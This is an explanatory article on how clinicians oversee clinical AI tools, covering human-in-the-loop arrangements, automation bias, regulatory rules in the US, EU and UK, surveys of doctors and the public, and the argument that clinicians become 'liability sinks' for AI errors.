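# The Clinician's Duty to Catch AI Errors in Healthcare

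## Why clinical AI has a clinician check its output

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that turns patient data, such as blood results, a scan or the audio of a consultation, into something a health service can act on: a risk score, a suspected tumour, a drug dose or a page of notes. Most of it relies on machine learning, meaning that developers train it on many past cases instead of writing out its rules. Hospitals mostly adopt such software on the condition that a doctor, nurse or other clinician reviews its output and steps in when it is wrong. According to *Clinical AI in Radiology* (2026), radiologists usually review and edit the output before it enters the patient's official record and make the final interpretation themselves.

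A clinician has to check the output of clinical AI because the software makes mistakes, sometimes for lack of information that anyone at the bedside would have. Someone also has to answer for the result. No legal system treats an AI system as a legal person (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, 2023), so the software cannot owe a patient a duty or pay compensation. Some laws, including the European Union's AI Act, also require human oversight of high-risk systems.

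### Kinds of clinical AI

How clinicians check AI output depends a good deal on the tool. A risk alert recalculates a patient's chance of a bad event and warns staff when the number passes a threshold. The Epic Sepsis Model, built into a widely used electronic record system, does this for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Its second version produces a new score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 minutes. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested it on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area, with the alert threshold set at 25. They found 6 false alerts for every true one when they counted each hospitalisation once, and 24 when they judged each prediction separately. For ward staff, checking therefore largely means dismissing false alerts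 while still recognising the true ones.

Image-reading software marks or scores findings on scans. MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's breast screening programme, used software that scored each mammogram for risk. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, low- and intermediate-risk images went to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, so a radiologist still looked at every image. The radiologists also received decision support, meaning software that informs or advises a clinician who makes the final decision. An expert panel reported in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026) that the AI-supported arm found 29% more cancers per thousand women than the standard arm, while radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

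A treatment recommender goes further and proposes a specific action. Researchers at Imperial College London built AI Clinician, the main example in *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020). It uses 48 features from the electronic record of a patient with sepsis to propose doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for each four-hour window. It is a proof of concept, and the review *Transforming sepsis management* (2025) still listed it as undeployed.

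Other tools draft text, such as replies to patients' messages or the notes of a visit. An "ambient scribe" records the consultation and drafts a note for the clinician to sign. Meijer and de Jong (2026) report in *Transforming Cardiology with AI* that a scribe cut documentation time by about 30% per outpatient visit in their Amsterdam cardiology clinic. It also turned pantoprazole, a drug for stomach acid, into *plantenzorg*, Dutch for "plant care". Specialists there tended to sign junior doctors' notes after a quick scan. The two cardiologists concluded that this habit was unsafe with AI drafts, because nobody expects mistakes of that sort and they are easy to miss. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (2026) reports that, across 200 encounters, clinicians changed orders, symptoms and prescriptions far more often than they changed style.

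Conversational systems deal with patients directly, for instance by making routine follow-up calls or answering common questions. No clinician sits in on each conversation, so staff read the transcripts afterwards and follow up the ones the system flags. These systems are therefore a form of autonomous clinical AI, which means their output takes effect without a clinician reviewing that case first. Software that renews prescriptions by itself is another form. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent programme in Utah that allows AI models to refill medications.

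### In, on and out of the loop

These arrangements are usually classified by where the person stands in relation to the "loop" that runs from data to action. With a human in the loop, a person must review or approve each output before it takes effect, as the Amsterdam cardiologists do when they sign a note. With a human on the loop, the AI acts while a person monitors it and either steps in on flagged cases or reviews samples. With the human out of the loop, the system completes routine cases without anyone monitoring them as they happen. In the version that Poursoltan and colleagues call "automated", staff still resolve the cases that the system hands over and monitor overall safety.

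These labels are not standardised. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a taxonomy that adds humans over, under and along the loop. The label for a piece of software can also change with how it is used. A deterioration score has a human in the loop if it prompts a nurse to assess the patient, but a human on the loop if it dispatches an outreach team automatically and staff later audit a sample of the calls. Hospitals can also run a tool silently at first, logging its output but hiding it from staff, as was done with the sepsis model when Tuttle and colleagues collected their data. Poursoltan and colleagues do not regard full automation as the natural end point, and think a human in the loop may remain the right arrangement for many uses.

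### From data to treatment

A clinician in the loop could prevent an error at four stages, each requiring different knowledge. Suppose an intensive care unit used AI Clinician. Habli and colleagues identified most of the difficulties described below.

1. Data go in. The clinician can correct or supplement the record, but has to know what is missing from it or wrong in it. Some fluid losses never reach the electronic record, so the software may call for more fluid when anyone at the bedside can see that the patient is already waterlogged. A bizarre blood result may come from a badly taken sample.
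2. A recommendation comes out. The clinician can question it, and for that needs to know how well the tool performs on patients like this one and, ideally, how it arrived at this dose. The second is often unavailable even to the designers. Some general knowledge of the method still helps. AI Clinician treats care as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which the next step depends only on the patient's present state. It takes no account of earlier states, and so may propose abrupt changes in vasopressor dose that go against usual practice.
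3. The clinician accepts the recommendation or overrides it, which means rejecting or replacing it. An override takes an independent view of the right treatment and enough time to form one.
4. The patient receives the treatment. Staff can still stop or adjust it if they know what response to expect and how soon harm would show.

The arrangement is under most strain at the third stage. Habli and colleagues probably overstate the dilemma when they say that clinicians must either work out their own answer every time, in which case the tool adds little, or accept the advice blindly. A doctor can reject fluids for a patient who already has too much fluid without recalculating the dose. But a quick check only catches errors that clash with something the doctor already knows, so a plausible but wrong dose will pass. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence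 shows it to be wrong, adds to the difficulty.

Morgan, Hashem and colleagues (2023), in *'Team-in-the-loop'*, observe that teams, rather than single clinicians, do much of the overseeing in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Senior doctors question juniors about their reasoning, specialists meet to settle a treatment plan, and one named consultant is responsible for each admitted patient. A junior doctor can explain to a consultant why she chose a dose, but she can explain much less if opaque software suggested it.

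### Supervising machines before medicine

The idea that a person should back up an automatic system is much older than clinical AI. Morgan and colleagues trace it to safety-critical engineering, where the human served as the fail-safe. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, where the person prevents unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises the consequential act; and machine learning, where the person's corrections become training data. The clinician's role draws mostly on the first two. Aviation law also settled early who is responsible for the outcome. A US federal rule makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the operation of the aircraft, and courts have consistently upheld it (Elish, 2019, *Moral Crumple Zones*), although software now does most of the flying.

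*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper by a psychologist at University College London, examines how such a role affects the person in it. Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She argued that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates whatever he can and leaves them the tasks he could not work out how to automate. The operators' remaining job is to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

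Taking over is hard because failures are unusual situations that require more skill than normal operation, and the operator is out of practice. Manual skills fade without use, and knowledge becomes harder to recall when people rarely use it. An operator who has only been watching also lacks a feel for the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never have those skills.

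Watching the plant is no easier. Studies of vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Keeping a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. More fundamentally, if the plant installed a computer because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has no clear standard for judging the computer's decisions. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. She recommended regular hands-on control and simulator practice, among other remedies, and added that the most successful systems, where people rarely step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

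Bainbridge's argument draws on earlier studies and industrial experience rather than a new experiment, and some parts apply to medicine better than others. A radiologist who reads every mammogram stays in practice and is not watching an unchanging dial. Someone auditing a small sample of automated phone calls is much closer to Bainbridge's operator. A doctor can also partly avoid the impossible task by examining the patient and learning things that the computer never received. Loss of skill looks harder to avoid, because a doctor who is given every sepsis dose has little chance to practise choosing one. Mitchell and colleagues think the same irony now applies to AI agents (programs that carry out many steps on their own), because users approve so many requests that they stop paying close attention to them.

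### The moral crumple zone

When a rare intervention fails or never comes, the person who should have made it is easy to identify and tends to be blamed. Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure over which they had limited control, which protects the technology's reputation.

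Her cases come from outside medicine. During the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers reported human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator, and managers had let a recurring blockage go unrepaired. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots mishandled the stall that followed. All 228 people on board died. News coverage focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

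In the third case, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had misidentified her, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off whenever Uber's own system was driving. The safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, pleaded guilty to endangerment five years later and received three years of supervised probation, according to Reuters' *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023). Porter and colleagues accept that the driver was negligent but object that she alone carried criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures.

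Elish chose these accidents to illustrate a pattern, so they cannot show how common it is. She also writes more about public blame than about law, where the counterpart is the liability sink, a person who absorbs legal liability for a system's failures that others also caused. She offers a medical counterexample. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiotherapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. The blame went to the manufacturer. The technicians had no way of seeing the fault, and the public heard of it only after months of inquiry. If these circumstances protected the technicians, a clinician who formally approves each AI output is in a weaker position, because there is a record of when they could have rejected it.

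### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Arguments about who is "responsible" for an AI error often treat several questions as one. Porter and colleagues, drawing on the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, distinguish between causing an outcome, having a duty that comes with a role, being morally answerable and being legally liable. An ordinary hospital accident shows the difference. A nurse sets up an infusion pump, and the patient receives ten times the intended dose of morphine.

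The nurse's keystrokes may be one cause of the overdose and a confusing keypad another. Checking the rate was her responsibility, meaning a duty of her role that she had before anything went wrong. Accountability comes afterwards. She may have to explain herself and may deserve blame, provided that she had enough control over what happened and understood it well enough. Liability is the legal consequence, whether compensation or punishment. Habli and colleagues stress that moral accountability and legal liability can each exist without the other.

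Negligence is legal fault for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. In common law countries such as England and the United States, the patient has to show that the nurse owed a duty of care, that she breached it, and that the breach caused harm of a kind the duty covers. Typing the wrong rate and never checking it would probably be a breach. The claim fails if the patient would have suffered the same harm anyway.

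A clinician breaches their duty by falling below the standard of care, the level of care legally expected of a reasonable clinician in the same situation. A bad outcome alone does not prove a breach. Under the *Bolam* test, named after a 1957 case, English courts consider what a reasonable body of practitioners in the same field would accept as skilled care. If nurses ordinarily ask a colleague to check a morphine pump, skipping that step counts against a nurse.

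Vicarious liability makes an employer liable for an employee's wrong. A hospital is liable for a nurse's wrong even if it trained its staff well and bought a good pump. But the patient must first prove that wrong, so the claim against the hospital depends on the nurse's conduct. The hospital's liability is less certain for doctors who work as independent contractors, as many in American hospitals do.

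If instead the nurse entered the correct rate and the pump delivered a different one, the case falls under product liability, which makes a maker or supplier liable for harm caused by a defective product. This liability is often strict, meaning that the patient has to prove the defect and the harm but not that the maker was careless. Clinical software fits this category less well than a pump does. Most American courts have so far hesitated to apply product liability to it, apparently because they assume that the software only advises and the physician decides.

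## The case for making the clinician decide and answer for the decision

Courts that hesitate to apply product liability to clinical software seem to assume that the software advises and the physician decides. Many doctors, professional bodies and regulators support this division. They think AI may detect, draft and recommend, but a qualified person should make any decision that matters to a patient and answer for it.

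The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of doctors in the United States, adopted policies in June 2026 that treat AI as an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker, as Physicians Practice (2026) reported. Johnetta Blakely, an oncologist in Tennessee, argued in an interview for Gallagher and Blakely's *Keeping Physicians in Charge of Oncology AI* (2026) that a physician should review whatever AI does when the stakes for a patient are high, and should personally click to send an order.

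Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard defend the view at more length in a commentary for the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, which UVA Research News summarises in *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). They accept that AI already matches or beats doctors at some tasks, such as diagnosing from a written case. They still think the clinician's lasting role is accountability, meaning "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty and answering for the decision".

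Whoever makes a decision usually also answers for it, but the two responsibilities can be separated. The AMA wants physicians to oversee AI, but its issue brief on liability also gives responsibilities to developers and healthcare organisations, according to Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. So someone can want the doctor to make the final decision without wanting the doctor to be liable for every failure.

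### Why a clinician

Software can diagnose a disease correctly and still recommend the wrong care for the patient. Parsons and Rodman distinguish diagnosis from management, the choice of tests, treatments and risks that suit a particular patient. Guidelines and trials reflect the people researchers studied. Many patients differ from those people because they have several illnesses, live in difficult circumstances or want something the trial did not measure. A patient with advanced cancer may prefer a summer at home to the extra months chemotherapy offers. "Deviating from the technically correct answer is often good medicine", the two doctors write, and someone must answer for the deviation.

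This argument is persuasive for choices between treatments, but much less so for reading a mammogram, because the patient's wishes have no bearing on whether there is a tumour. It also shows only that somebody who knows the patient should be involved before treatment starts, not that the same person must verify every earlier score and measurement.

Patients also need someone to turn to when things go wrong. Software cannot apologise or explain itself to a licensing board. The company behind it can answer questions, but few patients know which company that is. Henrietta Hughes, the Patient Safety Commissioner for England, reports in the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) that patients want AI to support clinicians rather than replace them, and want "clear accountability if things go wrong". A named doctor meets that wish better than a chain of suppliers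 does. But the person who is easiest to find is not always at fault. The argument most directly supports giving patients a contact who has to explain what happened and help put it right, which is a lighter burden than paying for all the harm.

Defenders also expect accountability to make people more careful. "A clinician who knows they will answer for the result weighs options differently", write Parsons and Rodman, who contrast this with a system that has nothing to lose. They add that a doctor who expects to see the patient again will consider which choices would preserve the relationship if the treatment goes badly. This is plausible, but it rests on reasoning about motives rather than a comparison of outcomes. The same motive can also do harm, since doctors who fear a lawsuit sometimes order tests that protect them more than they help the patient.

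Parsons and Rodman say that clinicians own a decision only if the clinician "still reasons about the decision and holds a stake in its outcome". A doctor who signs forty AI drafts at the end of a shift has a stake in the outcomes but has not reasoned about the decisions. By Parsons and Rodman's standard, that doctor is not fully accountable, even if the signature is enough to make the doctor liable. The case for making clinicians answer for decisions therefore depends on working conditions that they often do not set.

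Another argument is that AI is one more instrument with an error rate. Doctors have always acted on fallible tests, second-hand histories and other people's advice, and answered for what they did with them. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, accepts that this made it reasonable in 2024 to hold physicians responsible for their use of AI. A cardiologist cannot inspect the chemistry of a troponin test, which looks for heart damage, but knows that kidney disease can raise the result and interprets it accordingly.

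The comparison with a medical test fits some tools better than others. A risk score with published accuracy, tested on similar patients, is quite like a blood test. A generated summary of a patient's notes is not, because it can leave out an allergy in one case and invent a symptom in the next, and the text reads just as smoothly either way. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning quoted by the MHRA, says that generative AI can behave differently in different circumstances and can evolve after it is first deployed. Doctors learned the weaknesses of the troponin test over years of using it, but they have less chance to do this with software that its maker keeps updating. A recommender system such as AI Clinician also differs from a test because it offers a conclusion, not just evidence for one.

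Requiring a clinician's check is also practical, because nobody can know all of a tool's limits before hospitals use it. A regulator that insisted on proof that software was safe without supervision would keep useful tools out of hospitals for years. With a clinician checking, the hospital gets some of the benefit at once, a person stands between the software and the patient, and each override helps show where the software fails. Britain's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare used similar reasoning when it proposed staged authorisations, comparable to a learner driver's L-plates. The AMA also appears to leave room for a similar approach, since its October 2026 framework requires AI agents to earn clinical authority through evidence (Bruce, 2026, in *AMA*).

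This last argument conflicts with the one from accountability. If the check exists because the tool is unproven, good enough evidence should eventually end it, but Parsons and Rodman think no amount of diagnostic accuracy would release the clinician from answering for treatment. The practical argument also depends more than the others on clinicians noticing errors, which experiments can test. A check that misses many of the software's mistakes does little to justify using a half-tested tool, though a patient may still value having a doctor who answers to them.

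### How the view becomes a duty

Regulators have put the view into rules in different ways. American device law makes the clinician's review a reason for the regulator to stay away. In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act took some decision support out of the legal definition of a medical device, so that its makers do not need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The current interpretation is in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency issued on 29 January. Software qualifies only if it meets all four of these criteria:

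1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a laboratory instrument or sensor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's blood pressure or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they do not rely primarily on them.

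Software that analyzes scans fails the first criterion, however carefully a radiologist checks its output. Under the fourth, a clinician's check replaces a regulator's. The FDA recommends that makers meet this criterion by identifying the intended users and patients, listing the inputs, describing in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm, and pointing out missing or unexpected data for the individual patient.

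The FDA treats a clinician's lack of time as a reason to keep software under regulation. It holds that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision cannot meet the fourth criterion, because the professional probably would not have time to review the basis for its recommendation. It adds that automation bias gets worse in urgent situations. The agency will not regulate a tool that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it considers the same tool a device if it predicts trouble within the next 24 hours. By that reasoning, AI Clinician, which proposes doses in intensive care, would probably be a device too.

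For software that does qualify, the exemption depends on what the maker intends and discloses. It doesn't require the doctor to carry out the review or the hospital to make it possible. Reviewing "the basis" also doesn't necessarily mean seeing why the software proposed a particular drug for a particular patient. The FDA thinks it helps if clinicians can see how the logic applied to the individual, but its guidance is not binding, and a maker might reasonably argue that a summary of the method, the data and the test results is enough. A doctor can use such a summary to decide whether to trust the tool in general, but it is little help in judging whether a particular recommendation is wrong.

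The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop the systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and "disregard, override or reverse the output". Article 26 requires deployers, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

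These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that an AI device counts as high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it does for the vast majority. The duties were due to apply to these devices from 2 August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force in July 2026, moved the date to 2 August 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Manufacturers lobbied unsuccessfully for device law alone to govern their products. But the European Commission can now limit particular AI Act requirements where device law already contains equivalent ones, so Article 14 may take a somewhat different form when it applies in hospitals.

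In Britain the duty comes mainly as instructions to staff. NHS England, which runs the health service in England, tells patients in *Artificial Intelligence* that AI systems will not make decisions about their care. Its *Artificial intelligence guidance for health and care professionals* tells staff to use their own judgement and says the final decision "should be made in consultation with the patient". NHS England kept that wording when it last edited the guidance in May 2026. The guidance also draws on data protection law, which gives people a right to avoid purely automated decisions that significantly affect them. Any human review must therefore be substantial and "not just a token gesture". This standard is sensible, but the guidance gives no minimum time per case or other way to tell a substantial review from a token one.

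NHS England holds anyone who uses an ambient scribe both responsible and accountable for the accuracy of what goes into the record, according to HTN's *Ambient scribe technology guidance for healthcare and information governance professionals launches* (2026). A clinician is therefore answerable even for text they neither wrote nor said, such as a line about "plant care".

The World Health Organization (WHO) states the principle in its most general form. Its *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2021) advises governments, developers and health services that humans should remain in control of health-care systems and medical decisions. It also asks them to ensure that suitably trained people use AI under suitable conditions, and that people harmed by it can seek redress. The guidance is not binding, and it spreads responsibility more widely than most rules for individual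 doctors do.

The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the American bodies that license and discipline doctors. Its April 2024 policy, which Ashoo quotes, makes the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and accountable for any harm. Under the policy, the physician must interpret the output and justify the decision, even though they may be unable to explain how a complex system reached its recommendation. The boards that might adopt the policy can take away a doctor's licence, although the policy itself is not law.

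Texas has gone further by requiring review by statute. Senate Bill 1188, enacted in 2025, allows a practitioner to use AI to help with diagnosis or treatment recommendations. Among other conditions, the practitioner must review all records created with AI, in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. The practitioner must also tell patients about the use of AI. The duty to review falls on the individual practitioner, regardless of what the hospital bought or how many records the software produces.

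The rules differ in how much help they give the person who does the checking.

| Rule | Time for the check | Training or information |
|---|---|---|
| FDA exemption | Excludes time-critical uses; reserves no time in others | Recommends that makers explain the software; no training |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | No set time, though "necessary support" could include it | Deployers must choose trained, competent overseers |
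| NHS England | None | Organisations should ensure that users understand what accuracy the tool needs |
| WHO | None | Calls for suitably trained users |
| State medical boards' policy | None | Encourages education about AI |
| Texas law | None | None |

None of these rules protects a clinician from liability for an error that slips through a conscientious check. Separately from the rules, an employer or insurer may cover staff, and a patient may have a claim against the maker, in Europe under the revised Product Liability Directive. The Professional Standards Authority, which oversees Britain's regulators of health professionals, found in its own legal analysis that clinicians risk being responsible for the consequences of using an incorrect AI output. In *If clinicians could be held liable for AI errors*, it asks whether they shouldn't then have guidance on how to use AI. The EU's Article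 26 comes closest to matching the duty with the means to carry it out, but hospitals do not yet have to follow it for medical devices.

### What doctors and the public want

Doctors mostly endorse the principle. On 30 July 2026 Sermo, which runs an online network for doctors, polled 116 US clinicians for *AI Is Moving Faster Than Healthcare Can Keep Up*. All but one (99%) agreed that physicians should keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations. Asked for the single most important safeguard, 53% chose mandatory physician review before anyone acts on a recommendation. Regulatory oversight came second, with 20%.

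EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports that no respondent wanted AI to manage routine clinical decisions without oversight, but more than half accepted that some AI recommendations could go straight to patients. Only 42% thought a physician should always review recommendations before patients see them, while 49% would allow exceptions for low-risk or very specific circumstances and 9% would allow unreviewed recommendations in most situations.

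The respondents agreed almost unanimously about final authority but much less about who should answer for harm. Regulators were the most common choice for primary responsibility, at 29%, followed by physicians at 27%, while 89% thought that developers should share it. This pattern fits the AMA's position better than the medical boards'. A larger AMA survey of 1,692 physicians in early 2026, described in The ASCO Post's *AMA Survey Finds Rapid Growth in Physician AI Adoption*, also fits that position. The physicians ranked clear liability frameworks highest among regulatory steps that would build their trust in AI, according to Healthcare Innovation's *AMA Survey* (2026).

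Sermo's figures should be read with some caution. Sermo collected every response through its own platform within five hours, and although its write-up refers to "physicians", the sample included nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Even if the 116 respondents were a random sample, the 53% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Doctors also have a professional interest in keeping the final decision. Still, even with a good deal of sampling error, the 99% result would remain a large majority.

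In March and April 2026, the Health Foundation, an independent charity, and the polling company Ipsos held workshops in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff with 78 participants who broadly reflected the UK population. According to Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities*, participants cared most about accuracy. They generally expected an AI tool to be at least as good as the relevant clinician would be with enough time in a real-world setting. They saw human oversight as an important safeguard, especially for riskier uses such as diagnosis, and valued speed only once accuracy and oversight were secure. They would accept lighter regulation of administrative tools if robust oversight stayed in place for every use.

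Writing for the foundation in *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care*, Thornton, Gardner and colleagues (2026) describe public support for AI as conditional on strong safeguards. Workshops with 78 people are better at showing how people reason than how many hold a view, but polling supports the finding. For *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026), the foundation surveyed 8,000 members of the public and 2,000 NHS staff in August and September 2025. Clinical Services Journal's *Public back new NHS App functions, but many remain cautious about AI* reports that members of the public, when offered trade-offs, consistently put safety, human oversight and robust regulation ahead of speed or convenience.

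These findings give health services a good reason to keep a clinician involved, since patients who distrust a tool may refuse it. But they do not show that the clinician's check works, because neither the workshops nor the surveys measured how many errors a reviewer catches. People can want a safeguard that fails, and some of the public already suspect that this one might. An earlier Health Foundation survey included 7,200 members of the public, according to Clinical Services Journal's *Majority of NHS staff support using AI in patient care*. Of these, 30% thought the main disadvantage of AI would be that staff would not question its outputs and so might miss errors. The public sample as a whole was also much more likely to support AI in decisions about care if a human checked its output.

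## The case that clinicians are blamed for errors they cannot control

Most critics of the clinician's check object that a doctor who approves an AI output becomes legally responsible for mistakes the doctor had no realistic way of noticing. They accept that doctors should make the decisions. Later critics have borrowed the version of this objection in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024). Its lead author, Tom Lawton, who heads clinical AI at Bradford's teaching hospitals, described himself as "a potential liability sink" in the declaration of interests.

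### How a clinician becomes a liability sink

A recommender system usually takes electronic data about a patient and proposes a treatment, which the clinician either accepts or replaces. Lawton and colleagues give the example of a diabetes system that recommends starting insulin based on coded entries in the patient's record. The doctor, who has talked to the patient, may know of good reasons to wait, but can use that knowledge only by rejecting the recommendation and deciding without the software. Lawton and colleagues think this wastes what clinicians do best, which is to combine the science with what the patient wants, and reduces them to "a sense-check on, or conduit for, the machine".

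Clinicians are also poorly equipped to check the software's recommendations. The doctor in the example may know nothing about the system's training data, and so may not realise that it is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds. Seeing the recommendation may also make the doctor doubt a correct assessment. Making a decision before seeing the software's answer helps a little, but only if the two agree. If they disagree, the doctor still has to choose between their own judgement and a recommendation they cannot examine.

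Yet this is the choice that counts in law. NHS England wants a health professional to make the final decision, and Lawton and colleagues note that its guidance makes the professional potentially accountable for that decision in court. Developers have little reason to want this to change, because software that only supports a clinician is cheaper and quicker to bring to market than software that makes the diagnosis. Lawton and colleagues compare the clinician to a heat sink, which draws unwanted heat away from the rest of a system, because the clinician takes on liability that the people who designed, approved, bought and ran the software might otherwise have shared.

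The argument fits some tools much better than others. Lawton and colleagues acknowledge that most AI in radiology highlights suspicious areas and leaves the report to the radiologist, who can see the same image. They also compare clinicians to Tesla drivers, because in many collisions Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact. A doctor deciding about insulin usually has far longer, but lacks information about the software, which extra time alone would not provide.

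### Why the claim reaches the clinician first

Suppose the diabetes system recommends insulin for someone who does not need it, the doctor agrees, and the patient collapses with dangerously low blood sugar. In England the patient could try to sue the doctor, the NHS trust that employs the doctor, or the software's developer. Lawton and colleagues explain why the developer would probably be the least attractive target.

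Negligence claims against doctors are familiar to the patient's lawyers. They need the medical records and an expert witness who will say that no responsible body of doctors would have started insulin. They do not have to explain how the software works. If the claim succeeds, the trust is vicariously liable for the damages and can afford to pay them.

A claim against the developer is harder in almost every respect. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for defective products, but the patient would have to identify and prove the defect. That is slow and expensive when even the software's designers may be unable to explain why it gave a particular answer. Courts assess whether a product was defective when the producer supplied it, so a fault introduced by a later update may not count. The producer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the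 scientific knowledge of the time. According to *Product liability* by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, the few reported cases suggest that claimants struggle to prove defect and causation in complex technical disputes of any kind.

The Act may not cover the software. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted the legal statement *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group whose opinions do not bind the courts. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, the Taskforce thinks that software supplied on its own or as an online service will fall outside the Act because it is unlikely to count as "goods". Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) explains that, on this view, a chatbot is probably not a product, but radiology equipment with AI built into it might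 be. Mondaq's *Doctors bots and the buck* says the position is not entirely settled. In October 2026, the Law Commission proposed changing the law to count software and AI as products.

The patient could instead sue the developer for ordinary negligence. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) describes an example from the Taskforce's statement in which the developer of an application that reads scans may owe a duty of care if it knew, or should have known, that the output was likely to contain errors, that radiologists would find them difficult to detect, and that they would cause harm. So English law may well make developers liable for some errors that clinicians cannot catch. The patient would still need evidence of what the company knew, most of which is likely to be in the company's own files.

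The doctor or the trust also cannot easily recover the compensation from others. Under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, a defendant who must compensate the patient can seek a contribution from anyone else liable for the same harm. But the defendant must first establish that the developer is liable, which raises the same difficulties, and the developer may have excluded such claims in its contract. Clyde & Co advises healthcare providers to secure robust indemnities when they buy AI, but an individual doctor usually has no part in that negotiation.

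A patient who sues the clinician for these reasons may still lose. Clyde & Co points out that if the clinician reasonably relied on an AI output that turned out to be wrong, the defence will argue that there was no breach of duty and the claim fails. If the system recommended insulin because it performs badly for patients of that ethnic background, and neither the developer nor the trust had told anyone, the doctor would have a good defence. The patient might then have to sue the developer after all. When an error is hidden from clinicians, English law seems more likely to leave the patient without compensation than to make the doctor pay.

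The trust is more exposed to liability than the doctor. It owes patients a "non-delegable" duty, meaning it stays responsible for proper care even when someone else provides part of it. Clyde & Co therefore thinks a trust is unlikely to escape liability by arguing that the tool was defective. A trust must also choose suitable tools and train its staff, and a patient could sue if it fails to. Lawton and colleagues accept that such claims are possible but expect a claim against the individual clinician to remain easier because it takes less evidence.

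### The suspicious nodule

Doctors can get into trouble for rejecting AI as well as for following it. *Clinician in the loop*, a *BMJ* analysis by Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), describes an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and sees a nodule that looks like a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags the same nodule as highly suspicious of cancer. If the doctor accepts the alert, the patient may receive unnecessary and potentially harmful care. If the doctor overrides it, they have to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not taking a biopsy. If the alert then proves correct, the patient suffers from the delay and the doctor may be liable for it.

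| | Clinician accepts the alert | Clinician overrides the alert |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right: the nodule is cancer** | Harm: none from the decision, since treatment starts on time. Legal exposure: low. | Harm: late diagnosis and treatment. Legal exposure: high, with a rejected warning on record. |
| **AI is wrong: the nodule is a cyst** | Harm: needless biopsy and worry, perhaps further treatment. Legal exposure: some, but usually limited if the harm is small. | Harm: none. Legal exposure: low, at the cost of time spent on explanation and paperwork. |

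Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe the danger of a mistaken override. The other legal entries follow from the ordinary rules of negligence. Wrongly overriding an alert is legally riskier for the doctor than wrongly accepting one. A missed cancer can be a serious injury, whereas a needless biopsy is usually a minor one, and the alert gives the doctor a reason for having done it. So a doctor who mainly wants to avoid a lawsuit should accept the alert even while believing it is wrong, which would defeat the purpose of having a doctor check it.

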